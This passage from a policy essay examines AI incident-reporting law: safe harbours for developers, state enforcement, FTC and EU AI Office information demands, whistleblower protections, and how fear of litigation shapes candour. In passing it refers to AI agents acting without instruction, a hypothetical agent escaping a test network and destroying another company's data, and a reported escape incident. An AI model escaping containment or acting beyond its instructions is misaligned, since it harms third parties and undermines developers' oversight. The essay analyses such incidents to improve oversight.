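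Aviation reporting protects individuals from a penalty that the FAA controls. AI reports usually come from companies, which have much to fear from customers and private plaintiffs. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among thousands, but readers may easily guess which of six developers ran a particular test. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine their reports as well as remove names, which would make guessing harder but leave out details that engineers need.

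#### GovAI's proposal for a pilot

GovAI's recommendation to pilot safe harbours makes sense because nobody knows to what extent legal risk, rather than embarrassment or commercial secrecy, discourages AI developers from reporting. For example, an agency could offer protection for two years to companies that report actions their AI agents took without instruction within ten days, if nobody was injured and the companies preserve their logs.

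A better measure of the trial than the number of reports would be the share of incidents found by victims or researchers that the developer had already reported. The number of reports could rise just because agents were misbehaving more often. If the share rose from six out of 20 before the pilot to 14 out of 20 during it, the protection would probably have helped. A smaller increase could easily be due to chance, and better monitoring over the same period could account for some of it.

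#### Whether protection shields negligence

Critics can object that a safe harbour rewards carelessness. Suppose a developer ignores a warning that its test network is connected to the internet, and an agent escapes and destroys $20 million of another company's data. If reporting the incident gave the developer immunity, the victim would bear the loss, and the developer would have less reason to secure its next test.

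The argument against immunity for the incident itself is strong, but a safe harbour can protect the report without excusing the conduct. American railways must report accidents to the government, and a federal statute bars anyone from using those reports in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. Injured passengers can still sue and prove their case with other evidence. The 2022 cyber-incident law for critical infrastructure similarly keeps the required reports, and documents created solely to prepare them, out of court, but it does not protect other records.

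Applied to the lost data, such a rule would have these effects:

| Item | Could the victim use it in court? |
|---|---|
| The incident report | No |
| Notes written only to prepare the report | No |
| Server logs and the ignored warning | Yes |
| Testimony from the engineers about what happened | Yes |
| A false statement in the report | The agency could penalise it; the victim would still need other evidence |

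The original email can be used in court whether or not the developer copies the warning into its report. The developer therefore still has reason to secure its tests, and has less reason to leave the warning out of the report.

If reports are confidential, a victim may not know which company's agent attacked it, and so cannot sue anyone or request logs. The safe harbour should therefore apply only if the developer promptly tells the victim what happened, in a separate message without legal protection. A developer that fears a lawsuit may still prefer to stay silent, because that message gives the victim someone to sue. No safe harbour can remove this fear without weakening the victim's ability to sue.

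Even partial protection can change a company's decision. In the earlier example, reporting cost $5 million and concealment had a 20% chance of discovery, so only a penalty above $25 million made reporting worthwhile. If a safe harbour removed $3 million of the cost, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough. That is still far above any state maximum, so the states would also need higher penalties or better detection.

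A state safe harbour would also protect a developer less than a federal one. California can limit what its own officials do with a report, but it cannot stop a federal agency from demanding the same information. Only Congress could create a safe harbour that binds both federal and state authorities.

### When prevention fails

In all three states, to show that a large frontier developer failed to report an incident, the attorney general must prove in court that the event met the definition, that the developer knew enough for the reporting period to begin, and that it did not report in time. The records described above would help both sides, and many cases should settle once each has seen them. A settlement can also achieve more than the modest fines. For example, a developer might agree to search its logs every week and pay for an outside auditor for two years.

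New York's law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but, according to Davis Polk, provides no way to enforce that ban. A large developer can be liable for false statements about whether it follows its own safety framework. But if the developer misdescribed a model's dangers, the Attorney General would have to find some other violation, such as an incomplete model report. Private parties cannot sue under the act, though they may have claims under other laws.

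#### Demands from the FTC and the AI Office

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate without first showing that a company owed anyone a report. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. The FTC has not announced that either company broke the law.

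The FTC polices unfair or deceptive practices, so its questions differ from a state's. If a company advertises that it monitors every agent but monitors only some, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even if no agent had ever caused a reportable incident. Voluntary promises could create the same risk. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models more quickly. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". If OpenAI published a promise to disclose such incidents and broke it, the FTC might have a case where the states had none.

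European officials can also demand information about an event whether or not it was reportable. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission can fine a company that supplies incomplete information. A dispute over the definition of a serious incident matters less here, because the company has to answer either way. Lawyers who think the Act exempts testing could still challenge these requests on that ground.

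#### Whistleblowers as a check on silence

An agency can send a formal request only if it suspects that something happened. When a company stays silent, an employee may be the only person able to alert officials. LawAI explains that SB 53 protects any employee who tells the authorities that a developer has failed to file a required incident report. The protection applies even if the employee is wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe it. Companies therefore have a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody goes to the Attorney General unnecessarily.

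The protection is weaker when the event was not reportable. Employees responsible for managing critical safety incidents may still disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. An employee worried about an escape like the Hugging Face breach would have to judge whether it met the law's high threshold for such a risk, and might say nothing if unsure.

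SB 53's whistleblower protections also leave out contractors and outside evaluators. Staff at Irregular, the testing company involved in incidents at four developers, knew of the problem before the developers did, but SB 53 would not have protected them. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, but LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors, as well as dangers to public health that break no law. New York workers may therefore be better protected in some respects than Californian ones.

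California's maximum fine for retaliating against an employee is $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, because the employee can win damages and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised one, and inform the board of concerns every quarter. Managers will find it harder to ignore a concern that reaches the board, and directors may decide to report the event before anyone outside the company asks.

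The European Commission has launched a confidential Whistleblower Tool for technology workers and may interview company staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Interviews can help officials follow up on tips. For example, an anonymous message might reveal that a safety committee discussed an incident in August, and officials could then ask the committee's members why the company did not report it.

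#### How fear of litigation affects candour

The threat of enforcement encourages companies to file reports but can also make those reports less useful. Hoefer warned that a frank report can help plaintiffs and prosecutors. A company's lawyers will therefore want to leave out the details most useful for preventing another incident.

Cybersecurity offers evidence that this happens. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often took charge of investigations after a breach to keep the findings confidential. Some told investigators not to recommend improvements, and restricted who inside the company could read the conclusions. These practices left the company better prepared for a lawsuit but made it harder to prevent the next attack.

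AI developers could easily adopt the same habits after the FTC's demands. One remedy is to have engineers and lawyers write separate documents. The engineers would write a timeline of what the agent did, which controls failed and how staff repaired them, and the agency would receive it under the kind of protection railway reports have. The lawyers would give their opinion on liability in the other document, which the company could keep to itself. The original logs would remain available to courts, so a company would gain little by making the timeline vague.
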